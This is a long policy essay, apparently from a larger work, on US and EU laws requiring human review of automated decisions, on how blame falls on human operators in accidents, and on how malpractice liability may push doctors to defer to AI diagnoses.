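Laws that required a doctor to review claims did not stop Cigna's doctors from signing denials in an average of 1.2 seconds each. Legislators are now trying to write rules that are harder to satisfy with a quick signature, by specifying what a reviewer must look at or giving the reviewer a clear right to disagree. Some go further and bar software from part of the work.

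### Four groups of American laws

The wording of these laws varies widely, from "oversight" to "affirmative review". *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (Khan, 2026) sorts the recent American bills and laws into four groups.

The weakest laws and bills require only human review. A 2025 Virginia law says that AI may not make critical criminal justice decisions without "human involvement", which could mean almost anything. Other bills of this type exempt a company from disclosing its use of AI if a person has reviewed the document, and even a glance can count as review.

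Khan calls the next group "worker-in-command", because it gives workers authority over the software. One California bill, SB 1011, would give workers in critical infrastructure "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model. An earlier version also banned performance measures that might pressure workers to accept the model's recommendations. That ban would have been useful, because an employer can grant a right to override and then measure people on how quickly they clear cases, as Cigna did with its monthly scorecards.

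A third approach, taken by California's SB 947, gives more weight to the human's own evaluation. The bill covers the firing and disciplining of workers. According to the California Legislature's spring 2026 analysis, it would require a human reviewer to "conduct an independent investigation" and compile supporting information. If the reviewer could not corroborate the software's output, the employer could not use it against the worker.

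The remaining laws reserve particular tasks for people. A 2025 Texas law forbids health insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make a denial "wholly or partly". An Illinois nursing bill lists tasks that AI may not do, including nursing assessments and decisions to discharge patients. Laws of this kind preserve the most working hours, because a person must do the task from the beginning. But the Texas law covers only denials, so an insurer can still let software approve claims.

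### What California signed and vetoed

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 947 on 30 September 2026, after vetoing an earlier version in 2025. It takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026). The law bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on one primarily, a human must corroborate the decision with other information, such as managers' evaluations, peer reviews and personnel files, according to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026). The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it primarily used AI, describe the data the system used and name a person who can explain the decision.

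The signed law is narrower than the spring version, which required an investigation whenever an employer used the software's output to *assist* in a decision. The duty to corroborate now applies only when the employer "primarily relies" on the system, in the words of Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). An employer can therefore try to avoid the duty by arguing that the software was one factor among several.

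Corroboration also requires evidence that does not come from the same system. SmarterArticles describes a 2018 letter in which a lawyer for Amazon wrote that its software tracked warehouse workers' productivity and generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". Amazon denied that it fired people automatically and said supervisors could override the process. Suppose a similar system flags a packer for working too slowly, and a supervisor finds two earlier warnings in the packer's file. Those warnings are not independent evidence, because the system generated them from the same productivity figures. If the supervisor talked to the packer, they might learn that the scanner was broken.

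On the day he signed SB 947, Newsom vetoed two health care bills. One, AB 2575, would have required clinics and hospitals to notify staff that they were "authorized to override the output" of software that advises on patient care, according to a summary by the California Legislature (2026). It would also have protected clinicians who did so from retaliation. Newsom objected that the state's Labor Commissioner would have to settle questions about clinical standards beyond the office's expertise, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). His veto message did not discuss a separate provision on who would be liable when a clinician failed to override the software.

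The other bill, SB 903, would have let AI score a mental health questionnaire but required a licensed professional to interpret the result. Newsom thought its restrictions were too broad and objected in particular to making professionals directly approve routine screening results. He invited the legislature to keep working on the problem.

Newsom did sign AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement and bars AI from independently performing functions reserved for licence holders. This gives California's clinicians a stronger legal claim to make the decision, but not the specific protection against retaliation for disagreeing with the software that AB 2575 offered. That protection may matter more to a signer's leverage than formal authority, because a nurse who expects to lose shifts for overriding the software will probably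 do it less often.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's law on automated decisions addresses the claim that a person, not the software, made the decision. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers areas such as hiring, lending, housing and health care. It applies when software "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the output affects the result and is more than a trivial factor. An employer could try to avoid the law by saying that its recruiters saw a score but made up their own minds.

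The state attorney general adopted rules in November 2026 that make this harder. Under the text that Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes, the state presumes that a score, rank or recommendation influenced the decision if the employer reviewed it before or while deciding. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided:

- independently analysed substantial information other than the software's output
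- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority and expertise to conduct their own review.

Evidence that the employer has made a decision that went against the software also counts.

In one example from the rules, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at their AI scores. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the scores, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of having read the samples and done the interviews. A manager who only hires the top name on a ranked list cannot rebut the presumption.

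If an employer fails to rebut the presumption, the law's duties apply, but the failure is not an offence and does not mean that the employer discriminated. The employer must send a rejected candidate an explanation within 30 days. If the candidate asks for a human review, the employer must complete it within 45 days, and AI "may not assist". According to the law firm Seyfarth, the August draft said the reviewer should, where feasible, be independent of the original decision-maker and not that person's subordinate. The statute requires a review only to the extent commercially reasonable.

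Complying with these duties may take less work than avoiding them. Suppose 250 people apply for one job and software ranks them. Reading every application for five minutes would take about 21 hours. If the employer relied on the ranking instead, and 12 rejected candidates asked for a half-hour review, the reviews would take six hours. Many employers would presumably choose to rely on the ranking and automate the explanations. Colorado's presumption would then make employers more open about their use of AI and give some candidates a second chance, but most applications could still go unread.

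California's privacy rules, which take effect on the same day, set a different test. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a business falls outside the rules on automated decisions if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. This test of human involvement is fairly demanding, but it doesn't include Colorado's presumption that the score mattered.

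Colorado's version is not yet secure. As of early December, the rules were not final, and a court order in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI had suspended enforcement until two weeks after the judge's ruling. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies get 60 days to fix a violation. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wants a narrower presumption and at least 12 months to prepare. It also complained that the state had published no quantitative estimate of what compliance would cost (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

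### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union puts the main duty on the companies that build AI systems. Article 14 of its AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, education, policing and medical devices. The Act calls a company that develops such a system a provider and an organisation that uses it a deployer.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design a system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires the measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider must build them into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both.

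Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must make possible for the person overseeing the system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

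Paragraph 5 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers who consider this requirement disproportionate can exempt police, border and asylum authorities.

Deployers have their own duty under Article 26. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

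Article 14 requires a system that a person could override, but apart from the two-person check, it doesn't require anyone to review individual outputs. A bank could comply with a well-designed screen and a trained employee who almost never disagrees with the system's output. The Act may improve the conditions for review, but it guarantees few hours of reviewing, and an employer can take away an employee's veto by reassigning them.

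Article 14 was due to apply to high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit from 2 August 2026, but amendments that year moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

### Where the person enters the process

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) argue in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* that European law pays too little attention to when the software consults a person. They treat the person as the outside source in an oracle machine, an idealised computer from the mathematics of computation that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. They count a question as a "real query" only if different answers can lead the machine to different sets of possible results, and they do not count the power to stop the machine.

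This test separates three arrangements. In "trivial monitoring", the machine makes no real queries, and the person can only let it finish or stop it. In "endpoint action", it makes one real query at the end and returns the person's answer as the result. In "involved interaction", it makes more than one, perhaps with no fixed limit, and keeps working between them. Mathematically, the machine in the first case computes a function that doesn't depend on the human. The second case is a many-one reduction of the problem to the human, and the third is a Turing reduction.

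A car's route planner can work in any of the three ways. It can offer one route for the driver to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or take the driver's input throughout on when to leave, how many stops to make and what sort of roads to use.

By this test, a physician who can only accept or reject a finished prescription renewal is a trivial monitor. The label understates the physician's role, because the power to stop a renewal can protect a patient and is also the source of a signer's leverage. Chiodo and colleagues call stopping the machine a crucial safety role, but they think monitoring alone cannot meet the EU's demand for "effective" oversight, and they want regulators to encourage involved interaction. Article 14 does not clearly require such interaction, since its list includes the right to disregard an output and the right to stop the system.

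Involved interaction can make it harder to assign responsibility, according to the paper. Suppose software consults a physician 12 times while it works out a treatment, and the treatment harms the patient. The record of questions and answers helps explain how the software arrived at the treatment, but it may be very hard to tell which answer, or which software step in between, caused the harm. If there is only a single approval at the end, investigators can easily identify who gave it, but they learn little about how the software chose the treatment. Chiodo and colleagues call this an "unavoidable" trade-off between explaining a result and assigning responsibility.

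That claim seems too strong. The trade-off is plausible for tracing causes. But the law can decide in advance who is responsible for a result, as the English regulator did when it made named solicitors accountable for everything Garfield produces. Investigators could also sometimes rerun the software with one of the physician's answers changed to see whether the treatment changes.

The number of questions a person answers is also a poor measure of how much they contribute. Chiodo and colleagues point out that 20 yes-or-no questions are formally equivalent to one choice from a list of 2²⁰ (over a million) options. A person can answer 20 questions but cannot read a million options. The formal classification would stay the same even if they clicked through all 20 questions without thinking.

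### What the person is there to do

How much review a law should require depends on what the reviewer is for. The American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish nine roles in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). A person may correct errors, take over or shut the system down when it fails, give reasons that make a decision legitimate, or protect the dignity of the people it affects. The person may also be there to take the blame, stand in for human values, slow the process down, help users deal with the system, or simply keep a job. Crootof and colleagues call the last of these the "warm body" role.

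They warn legislators not to assume that pairing a human with a machine will combine the strengths of both. A law that doesn't specify the reviewer's job can easily put someone in a position where they can't do it. A reviewer meant to catch errors needs expertise, time and information that the software lacks, while one meant to slow a process down may need none of these. Colorado's human review gives rejected candidates a hearing, which may be worth having for their dignity even if the reviewer rarely changes the result. It is weaker as a way to correct errors because only people who ask get a review.

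Refusing to take part in something wrong doesn't clearly belong to any one of the nine jobs. It depends less on the reviewer's accuracy than on their authority and job security. A legislature that wanted to preserve such refusals would care more about AB 2575's protection from retaliation than about the number of questions in the software.

### Which reviews could an inspector check?

A stop button is easy to test and a signature leaves a record, but it is much harder to check whether someone "remained aware" of automation bias, as Article 14 puts it. The table compares several designs for a company that makes a million routine decisions a year. The times are illustrative assumptions, and each reviewer works 1,700 hours a year, as in the earlier examples.

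| What the person does | What an inspector could check | Time per case | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches and can stop the system | Whether the stop control works | 5 seconds | 1 |
| Approves the finished output | Who approved it, and when | 1 minute | 10 |
| Confirms it separately with a second person | Two separate records | 2 minutes in all | 20 |
| Answers the software's questions as it works | The log of questions and answers | 5 minutes | 49 |
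| Records a judgement before seeing the output | The order and content of the entries | 8 minutes | 78 |
| Corroborates the output from other evidence | Which evidence, and where it came from | 10 minutes | 98 |
| Does the whole task | Whether any software took part | 15 minutes | 147 |

Requiring reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the software's answer looks like the best compromise. The software can withhold its answer until then, and an inspector could confirm this from the timestamps. Reviewers could still cheat by entering something vague or consulting another AI first, but they could not simply copy the software's answer.

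Corroboration is harder to verify. An inspector can see which files a supervisor opened, but would need to trace the figures in those files to know whether the figures were independent. AI could also write a convincing account of a review that barely took place. Colorado's use of disagreement as evidence has a similar weakness, since an employer could occasionally override the software in minor cases. A careful reviewer of very accurate software might also go months without a good reason to disagree.

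The stronger designs preserve far more work, but they are expensive when they apply to every routine case. At the $2.47 a minute that an average general practitioner earned, a ten-minute corroboration costs $24.70. The example company earns $25 on a prescription renewal, so it would have almost nothing left and a strong reason to lobby for repeal. Dismissals are different because they are rare and matter a lot to the person concerned. If an employer with 50,000 workers spent two hours on each of 2,000 proposed dismissals a year, it would need only two or three full-time reviewers. A rule like that employs hardly anyone, but it is cheap enough to last, even though business groups opposed SB 947 on cost grounds too. Newsom's decisions fit this pattern, though two bills are not much evidence. He signed the bill on dismissals and vetoed the one that required a professional for every routine screening.

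Regulators could test reviewers more directly by planting cases with known mistakes, as researchers have done with physicians and radiologists, and counting how many mistakes the reviewers catch. The company would have to intercept the planted cases before they reached a pharmacy or a payroll office. Such tests would measure whether the review works, rather than how long it takes or how much paperwork it produces. They would also put the reviewers' jobs at risk, because the company would have good evidence for dropping human review if the reviewers caught few of the mistakes, or if a second AI model caught more for less money.

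## Who is blamed when an approved decision goes wrong?

A company might keep its reviewers even after tests showed that they caught few mistakes, because it could blame them for the ones they missed. The usual name for this role comes from *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology's reputation. This can happen without anyone planning it. Elish argues that automation spreads control among designers, managers, regulators and operators, but that after an accident the blame tends to fall on the nearest operator.

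### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

On 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off part of the cooling system while trying to clear a clogged pipe. The reactor shut down automatically, and a valve opened to release pressure but then jammed open, letting cooling water drain out. Emergency pumps started, but workers had left a valve in the backup pipes closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this.

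The operators had no direct reading of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded there was too much water. They shut off the remaining pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. Within two weeks the Los Angeles Times reported that investigators mainly blamed human error. A presidential commission also found systemic problems, but concluded that the accident would have been minor without "human failures". Yet designers had decided what the operators could see, and managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running.

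Thirty years later, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. The aircraft also lost the protection that normally stops a pilot from stalling it. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it. Neither pilot could tell from the controls what the other was doing. At one point the nose was so high that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning, which came back whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose.

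French investigators listed the sensors, the cockpit feedback and the crew's training among the causes, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish also criticises how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a set time to take over, so a failed handover can only count as the pilot's failure.

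Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how common the pattern is. The operators made things worse in both cases, and the Air France pilots had enough altitude to recover. But Elish argues that the operators received more of the blame than their share of control justified.

Elish also describes a case in which the manufacturer was blamed rather than the operators. In the mid-1980s, faulty software in the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, led to massive overdoses in six known accidents. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiries had already found the cause. Elish therefore expects operators to be blamed most straight after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has examined the design. But Elish studied public perceptions, not legal liability, so later court decisions have to be examined separately.

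### Uber's safety driver

In March 2018 a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a dark street in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but did not identify her as a pedestrian or recognize that she was moving into the car's path. Uber had turned off the automatic emergency braking and relied on the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to intervene. Authorities said Vasquez was watching a television show on a phone. Vasquez's lawyers said the show was playing on the passenger seat and Vasquez was looking at a work messaging program.

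Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carries at least a year in prison, according to ABC15. Newsday (2023) reported that Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had declined to charge Uber. Federal investigators found that the main cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road, but also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of drivers. The defence argued that a crash was inevitable once Uber put Vasquez in the car without a second employee.

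The criminal case fits Elish's argument fairly well. Vasquez could have watched the road, and a more attentive driver might have braked in time. But Uber had built its safety plan around a task that people do badly, watching a mostly reliable machine and reacting at once when it fails. Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that a regulator who requires such a task is in effect requiring a breach of duty. Uber reached a civil settlement with Herzberg's family, and Arizona's governor stopped its tests there, but only Vasquez faced criminal charges.

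### The verdict against Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). That made Tesla liable for about $43 million of the $129 million in compensation, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

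The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal is pending. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce Tesla's total to about $170 million.

Business groups argue in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) that the driver, McGee, was solely to blame. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and the groups argue that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs said Tesla should have limited where Autopilot worked, used a camera to check that drivers were paying attention, and made the car brake for hazards outside its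 lane. The groups reply that none of this was standard at the time. Electrek counters that Tesla's marketing led McGee to rely on Autopilot to prevent a crash. The two accounts are compatible, and the jury seems to have accepted some of each. It assigned McGee about two-thirds of the fault, but Tesla is to pay most of the money it awarded.

The jury reached its verdict six years after the crash, after seeing internal company evidence. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that some of the crash data did not exist, and the judge sanctioned the company for this. The data emerged only because an independent researcher recovered it. The case supports Elish's view that blame spreads once people examine the design, but the company usually holds the evidence they need.

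### Lawyers who filed invented cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about filings that relied on AI-invented material, usually citations to cases that don't exist. By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 decisions, 1,492 of them American, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company. People representing themselves account for 885 of the American entries and lawyers for 587. Entries involving American lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 in 2026.

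The penalties vary widely, and some entries record only a warning. Vaquill found that 116 of the 587 entries involved a professional sanction and 158 involved a payment, with a median of $3,000.

| Case | Penalty | What the court held against the lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, New York, 2023 | $5,000 | Misleading statements to the court |
| *People v. Crabill*, Colorado, 2023 | Suspension of a year and a day, with 90 days served | Falsely blaming an intern |
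| *Fletcher v. Experian*, Fifth Circuit, 2026 | $2,500 | Not being forthcoming |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit, 2026 | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court | Not disclosing the use of AI when correcting the errors |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon, 2025–26 | $110,204 | Deleting the fake cases but keeping the claims they supported |

In June 2026, a Canadian disciplinary tribunal ordered a lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations to pay C$31,150 in costs. An expert told Law Times that no Canadian court or tribunal had ordered more (*Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO*, 2026).

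Most of these lawyers were not moral crumple zones, because they could have looked up every citation before filing. Several also made things worse after someone noticed the errors. A Delaware case from November 2026 comes closer to Elish's pattern. A magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for it anyway. So at least one judge has been more lenient with a signer who had little chance to check the brief.

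Penalties may still deter lawyers even though the count is rising. Lawyers' use of AI has grown too, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were accurate or how many invented citations went unnoticed.

### Experiments on blame

Researchers vary an AI's advice in invented cases to measure how much it changes the blame, which court cases can't show. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. When the description mentioned no AI, 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient. The share was half when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

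Agreeing with the AI therefore protected the radiologist only slightly, while disagreeing with it made blame much more likely. When both had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third.

Blame also depends on how radiologists work. A follow-up with 282 participants, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, compared radiologists who read a scan once, with AI, and radiologists who read it first without AI and then again with it. Participants sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan twice, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). However, an employer has to pay for the second reading.

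In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose cancer patient had been harmed by a dose of chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the study with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German physicians, whose views matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. The table gives the average rating of the doctor's decision, from 1 (least reasonable) to 7.

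| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The doctors in the first two rows gave the same standard dose, but in 2020 participants rated the decision 1.22 points lower, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation, if the AI had advised against it. In 2023 the gap was 0.42 points among Americans and too small to distinguish from chance among German physicians. Rejecting advice to give the standard dose had the largest effect, at 1.14 standard deviations in 2020 and about 0.44 in 2023. The two American samples came from different survey companies, so the change may not reflect a shift in attitudes.

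Real jurors hear competing experts and discuss the case with one another, which could change these results. The experiments also concern doctors who chose a different treatment or missed a finding, and none covered a doctor who refused to approve anything because there was no time to check it.

### Needed, but on poor terms

A company that needs a licence holder to take the blame depends only weakly on that person, because any licence holder will do and one who asks awkward questions is less useful. Operators also have little influence over the design of the systems they answer for, as Elish said in MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019). Uber, for example, turned off the emergency braking and sent Vasquez out alone.

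Shorter reviews also concentrate the blame on fewer people. In the earlier example, ten physicians spend a minute on each of a million prescription renewals a year, so each signs 100,000. If the software makes a mistake in one of every 500 and the physician catches half, each physician approves 100 mistaken renewals a year. If one in 100 of those leads to a legal claim, each physician faces about one claim a year. With 15-minute reviews, 147 physicians would share the work, and even if they caught no more of the mistakes, each would face a claim about once every 15 years. An insurer could cover the cost of a claim every year, but the physician might still lose their reputation and perhaps their licence.

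Having a human to blame may not protect the company much from compensation claims. In the Benavides case, the share assigned to the driver, McGee, is about $86 million. Few drivers could pay that, so injured people have good reason to pursue the manufacturer as well. A human scapegoat is more useful against criminal charges and bad publicity, and this limits how much a company would pay for one. That amount would change if legislators moved more of the liability to companies.

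### A reason to refuse

The main reply to this criticism is that responsibility also gives a signer grounds to refuse. A lawyer who risks suspension can tell a partner they won't sign a brief until they have read the cases it cites, and Rule 11 supports them. Replacing that lawyer doesn't fully solve the partner's problem, because the next one faces the same penalty. The anaesthesiologists' rule against taking part in executions works the same way.

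The aviation rule that Elish criticises also supports this reply. It makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for, and [...] the final authority as to" the aircraft's operation. Elish reads the rule as assigning liability to pilots who share control with software, but it also entitles a captain to refuse to take off. Vasquez had similar responsibility but no comparable authority over how Uber ran its tests.

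Responsibility does most to strengthen a signer's refusal when the duty is clear in advance. A lawyer, for example, can check whether a cited case exists and prove that they checked. But a physician who overrides an AI learns only later whether the patient was harmed, and if so, the experiments suggest that jurors may hold the override against them. Htin describes the same problem for social workers, who are blamed for ignoring a risk score if a tragedy follows and for enforcing bias if they follow the score. Fear of blame could pressure these signers to approve whatever the software recommends. California's vetoed AB 2575 would have protected clinicians from retaliation, but such protection would remove only part of that pressure.

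Elish's account fits best when someone else sets the pace and decides what the operator can see, and a single dramatic accident draws attention to the last person involved. It fits less well when signers can check and change the work, as most of the sanctioned lawyers could. It also doesn't fit some cases of rubber-stamping. Cigna's doctors and the banks' robo-signers checked almost nothing, but the patients sued Cigna, and the mortgage companies paid the $25 billion settlement. The companies' own records showed the same practice repeated thousands of times, which made it hard to blame one careless employee.

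The same job can move from one category to the other without any change in the law. A lawyer who signs three AI-drafted motions a week can read every case cited in them and has good reason to refuse to sign a bad motion. If the firm raises the quota to 60, the lawyer has the same duty under Rule 11 but can no longer carry it out.

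## Does liability law keep the human in place or push the human out?

A lawyer or doctor who is liable for mistakes has a reason to check the work and grounds for refusing to sign. But liability can also make it risky to disagree with a machine that is usually right. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, argue that malpractice law could push specialists out of diagnosis this way, although nobody designed it to.

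### From better diagnoses to fewer specialists

A patient who sues for malpractice has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, the level of skill and caution the law requires of a professional. That standard rises as technology improves. Early MRI scanners cost about $2 million, plus $1 million to install, but hospitals can spread the cost over many patients, and in many cases a doctor who doesn't use MRI is now negligent.

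Froomkin and colleagues expect the same to happen with AI. Once it is demonstrably better at a type of diagnosis, a doctor who doesn't use it will fall below the standard. This should happen quickly in states where courts ask what was reasonable. It will take longer in the shrinking number of states where doctors can defend themselves by showing they followed customary practice. After that, relying on the AI will meet the standard, while a doctor who overrides it will take "a terrible malpractice risk". Accepting a ludicrous diagnosis could still be negligent, but overruling the machine in an arguable case would take courage.

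Demand for specialists then falls in stages. At first, hospitals pay for both the AI and the specialists who check it. To save money, they give each remaining specialist more cases, until specialists have time for little more than a basic reality check, while their liability stays the same. Eventually, the specialists rebel, their insurance costs offset much of the savings, or the AI becomes so reliable that hospitals and insurers force them out.

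The argument mainly concerns radiologists, pathologists and other consulting specialists, not the doctor who sees the patient. Its last step, a fall in demand for these specialists, hasn't happened in radiology, where hospitals are still short of staff. Froomkin and colleagues concede that cost-cutting alone could have a similar effect, so if demand does fall, that would not show that malpractice law was the cause.

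Some experimental evidence supports the step about overriding. Besides the missed brain bleed described earlier, Michael Bernstein's team tested a case in which a radiologist missed a fatal lung cancer. When an AI had flagged the cancer, 78.7 per cent of mock jurors sided with the patient, according to *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026). Bernstein worries that doctors will respond by ordering extra scans and examinations, which would protect them from lawsuits without requiring them to accept the AI's diagnosis. The extra tests would also create more work for radiologists, at least for a time.

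For now, the law may discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice. A legal analysis quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* concludes that the safest use of medical AI is to confirm what a doctor would have done anyway, because the law protects doctors who follow the existing standard of care. Froomkin and colleagues describe what happens after that standard changes.

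### Requiring a doctor as part of the standard

Froomkin and colleagues worry more about medical knowledge than about specialists' jobs. If nearly all diagnoses came from AI, later systems would learn mostly from the decisions of earlier ones. A consistent mistake could go unnoticed because no doctor was trying anything different.

They consider making doctors who override an AI liable only for gross negligence, but fear this would encourage too many overrides. They prefer to define the standard of care as AI plus meaningful review by a doctor. A hospital that let AI diagnose alone would then breach the standard, however accurate the AI was. A patient could still argue that a particular override was unreasonable, but could not treat every override as negligent.

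This would turn malpractice law into a sign-off requirement. Courts would have to decide what counts as "meaningful" review, and the requirement would give up most of the savings from needing fewer physicians. Froomkin and colleagues call it the least-worst solution and do not expect it to be permanent.

The benefit would also shrink as AI improved, because a doctor adds useful new training data only by overriding the AI correctly. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the number of errors a reviewer could correct fell from 80 to 8 with the better AI, but a hospital would still pay for all 1,000 reviews.

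Froomkin and colleagues also discuss taxing AI to fund a small corps of expert radiologists, who would monitor the systems' accuracy and create new training data. This might protect medical knowledge at much lower cost. But it would employ far fewer radiologists, and hospitals would not need their approval for each diagnosis.

### Does better performance create a duty?

Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, disputes the first legal step. Under English law, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what they did as proper. The courts set this test in *Bolam* in 1957 and added in *Bolitho* in 1997 that the opinion must have a logical basis. Berz argues that relying on a doctor's judgement is not illogical just because an AI performs better on average.

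An AI that beats the average doctor may not beat the doctor handling a given case. It may also do worse for patients who were rare in its training data, so always following it could improve average outcomes while harming a minority of patients. Doctors often can't see enough of how a system works to estimate its risk for the patient in front of them.

According to Berz, a duty to use an AI tool arises only if a regulator has approved it, a clinical guideline body such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed it, and doctors have enough information about its data and limits. For a duty to follow a particular recommendation, the doctor must also be able to understand, in clinical terms, why the tool made it.

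Once those conditions hold, Berz's position comes much closer to that of Froomkin and colleagues. The law would expect doctors to use the tool and to explain any decision not to. A patient's refusal or evidence of bias in the training data could be a sufficient reason, but "mere unease or anecdotal dissatisfaction" would not. A doctor who departed from an endorsed system's advice would also need a reason specific to the patient or to a known weakness of the tool.

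Doctors could still be liable for following the AI blindly when other evidence contradicted it. Berz therefore wants them to record how they weighed its advice. A court could draw conclusions against a hospital that failed to keep required records. Recording their reasoning would make a thoughtful override easier to defend, but it would take time that a specialist with a growing caseload may not have.

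Froomkin and colleagues and Berz disagree mainly over what triggers the duty. Froomkin and colleagues think strong evidence of superiority will eventually be enough, while Berz requires an institution to act on that evidence. The difference affects doctors' leverage because medical bodies help set standards. Berz mentions the Royal Colleges, which represent the medical specialties, alongside NICE. A profession could slow the adoption of AI by withholding its endorsement, even if individual doctors had little power to refuse. But NICE also considers cost, and a body that withheld endorsement for years from a clearly better system would have trouble showing that its position was logical, as *Bolitho* requires.

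### What a clinician can be expected to catch

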